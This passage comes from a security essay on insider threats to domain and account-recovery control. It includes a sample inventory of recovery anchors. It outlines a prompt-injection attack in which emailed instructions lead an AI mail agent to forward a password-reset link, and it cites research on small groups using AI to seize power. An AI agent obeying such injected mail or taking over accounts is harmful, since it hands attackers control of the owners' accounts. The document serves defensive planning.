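An outsider who steals a domain usually has only hours before the owner notices, but an employee who manages it can prepare for months by gradually adding recovery numbers and extra administrators, since each change will look like part of the job.

The employee also starts with more access than an outsider. An identity administrator does not need to steal a registrar login, and a hardware key does little to stop the employee who holds it. Alerts may go to the administrator who caused them. However, the employer knows who its administrators are, and an employee who misuses an account risks prison, as happened to Terry Childs, while an outsider in another country may never face trial.

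In their 2025 paper on AI-enabled coups, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar gave a broader reason to care about insiders. People who seize power have always needed many others to cooperate, and some may refuse. Advanced AI could do much of the work of these helpers, so a small group with exclusive control of the most capable systems might need far fewer people.

Account recovery is a small part of that concern. An administrator who could remove everyone else's access might control for a while who used a developer's models, much as Childs controlled San Francisco's network. Keeping that control would be harder, because the cloud provider could suspend the account and the data centre operators could switch off the machines. A company's leaders would also have little reason to steal a registrar login, since they can order changes.

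That last possibility affects who should be the second approver. A junior engineer who reports to the person asking for a change may find it hard to refuse. Someone outside that chain of command, such as the general counsel, is a better choice. Because a lawyer who approves every nameserver change without reading it provides no check, the company would have to give that person enough technical help to understand the request.

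### AI agents that can read mail

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks, and some people let one sort their email or answer it. If the mailbox also receives password resets, the agent becomes another holder of a recovery anchor:

Recovery mailbox = mailbox login OR domain control OR agent

Anyone who can read a mailbox could use the password reset links sent to it, even without permission to send mail. An agent that can also use a browser could open a link and choose a new password. It might do so by mistake, for example if somebody asked it to fix a login problem.

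An outsider could also try to exploit the agent. Language models sometimes follow instructions in the material they process, a weakness called *prompt injection*. An attacker could request a password reset, then email the mailbox with instructions to forward the reset link. Good filters and requiring a person to approve every outgoing message would reduce the risk, but keeping agents out of recovery mailboxes is simpler.

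An access review could easily miss the agent, because the employee's permissions haven't changed and the agent may appear only in a list of connected applications. When the employee leaves, somebody also has to revoke the agent's access, because disabling the employee's login may not end every connection the employee approved.

### A sample inventory

A developer can track this in a short table with one row for each recovery anchor. A "second approver" is someone whose consent the system requires. A written request for approval, like the note on escrow.com's account, doesn't count.

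The example below is for the hypothetical developer, and three of its rows describe arrangements that need fixing. The phone contract for the cloud root user is still in the name of a former head of finance, who could receive the recovery call. A founder personally owns the domain of a firm that the developer absorbed, and nobody has checked whether old accounts still use email addresses at that domain. An AI agent reads the operations mailbox, which receives password reset emails from several suppliers.

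| Anchor | Legal owner | People with access | Second approver | Last review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registrar login for the main domain | The company | Head of infrastructure, security lead | General counsel | 3 November 2026 |
| List of people who can lift the registry lock | The company, under its registrar contract | Security lead, general counsel | Head of infrastructure | 3 November 2026 |
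| DNS host | The company | Two network engineers | Security lead | 3 November 2026 |
| Email super-administrators | The company | Three IT administrators | Security lead | 12 October 2026 |
| Emergency accounts at the identity provider | The company | IT lead and security lead, with separate keys | General counsel | 12 October 2026 |
| Cloud root mailbox, on a separate domain | The company | Two members of the finance team | Security lead | 12 October 2026 |
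| Phone number for the cloud root user | Former head of finance | Former head of finance | None | Never |
| Domain of the absorbed firm | A founder | The founder | None | Never |
| Operations mailbox | The company | Four operations staff and an AI agent | None | 9 March 2026, before the agent had access |
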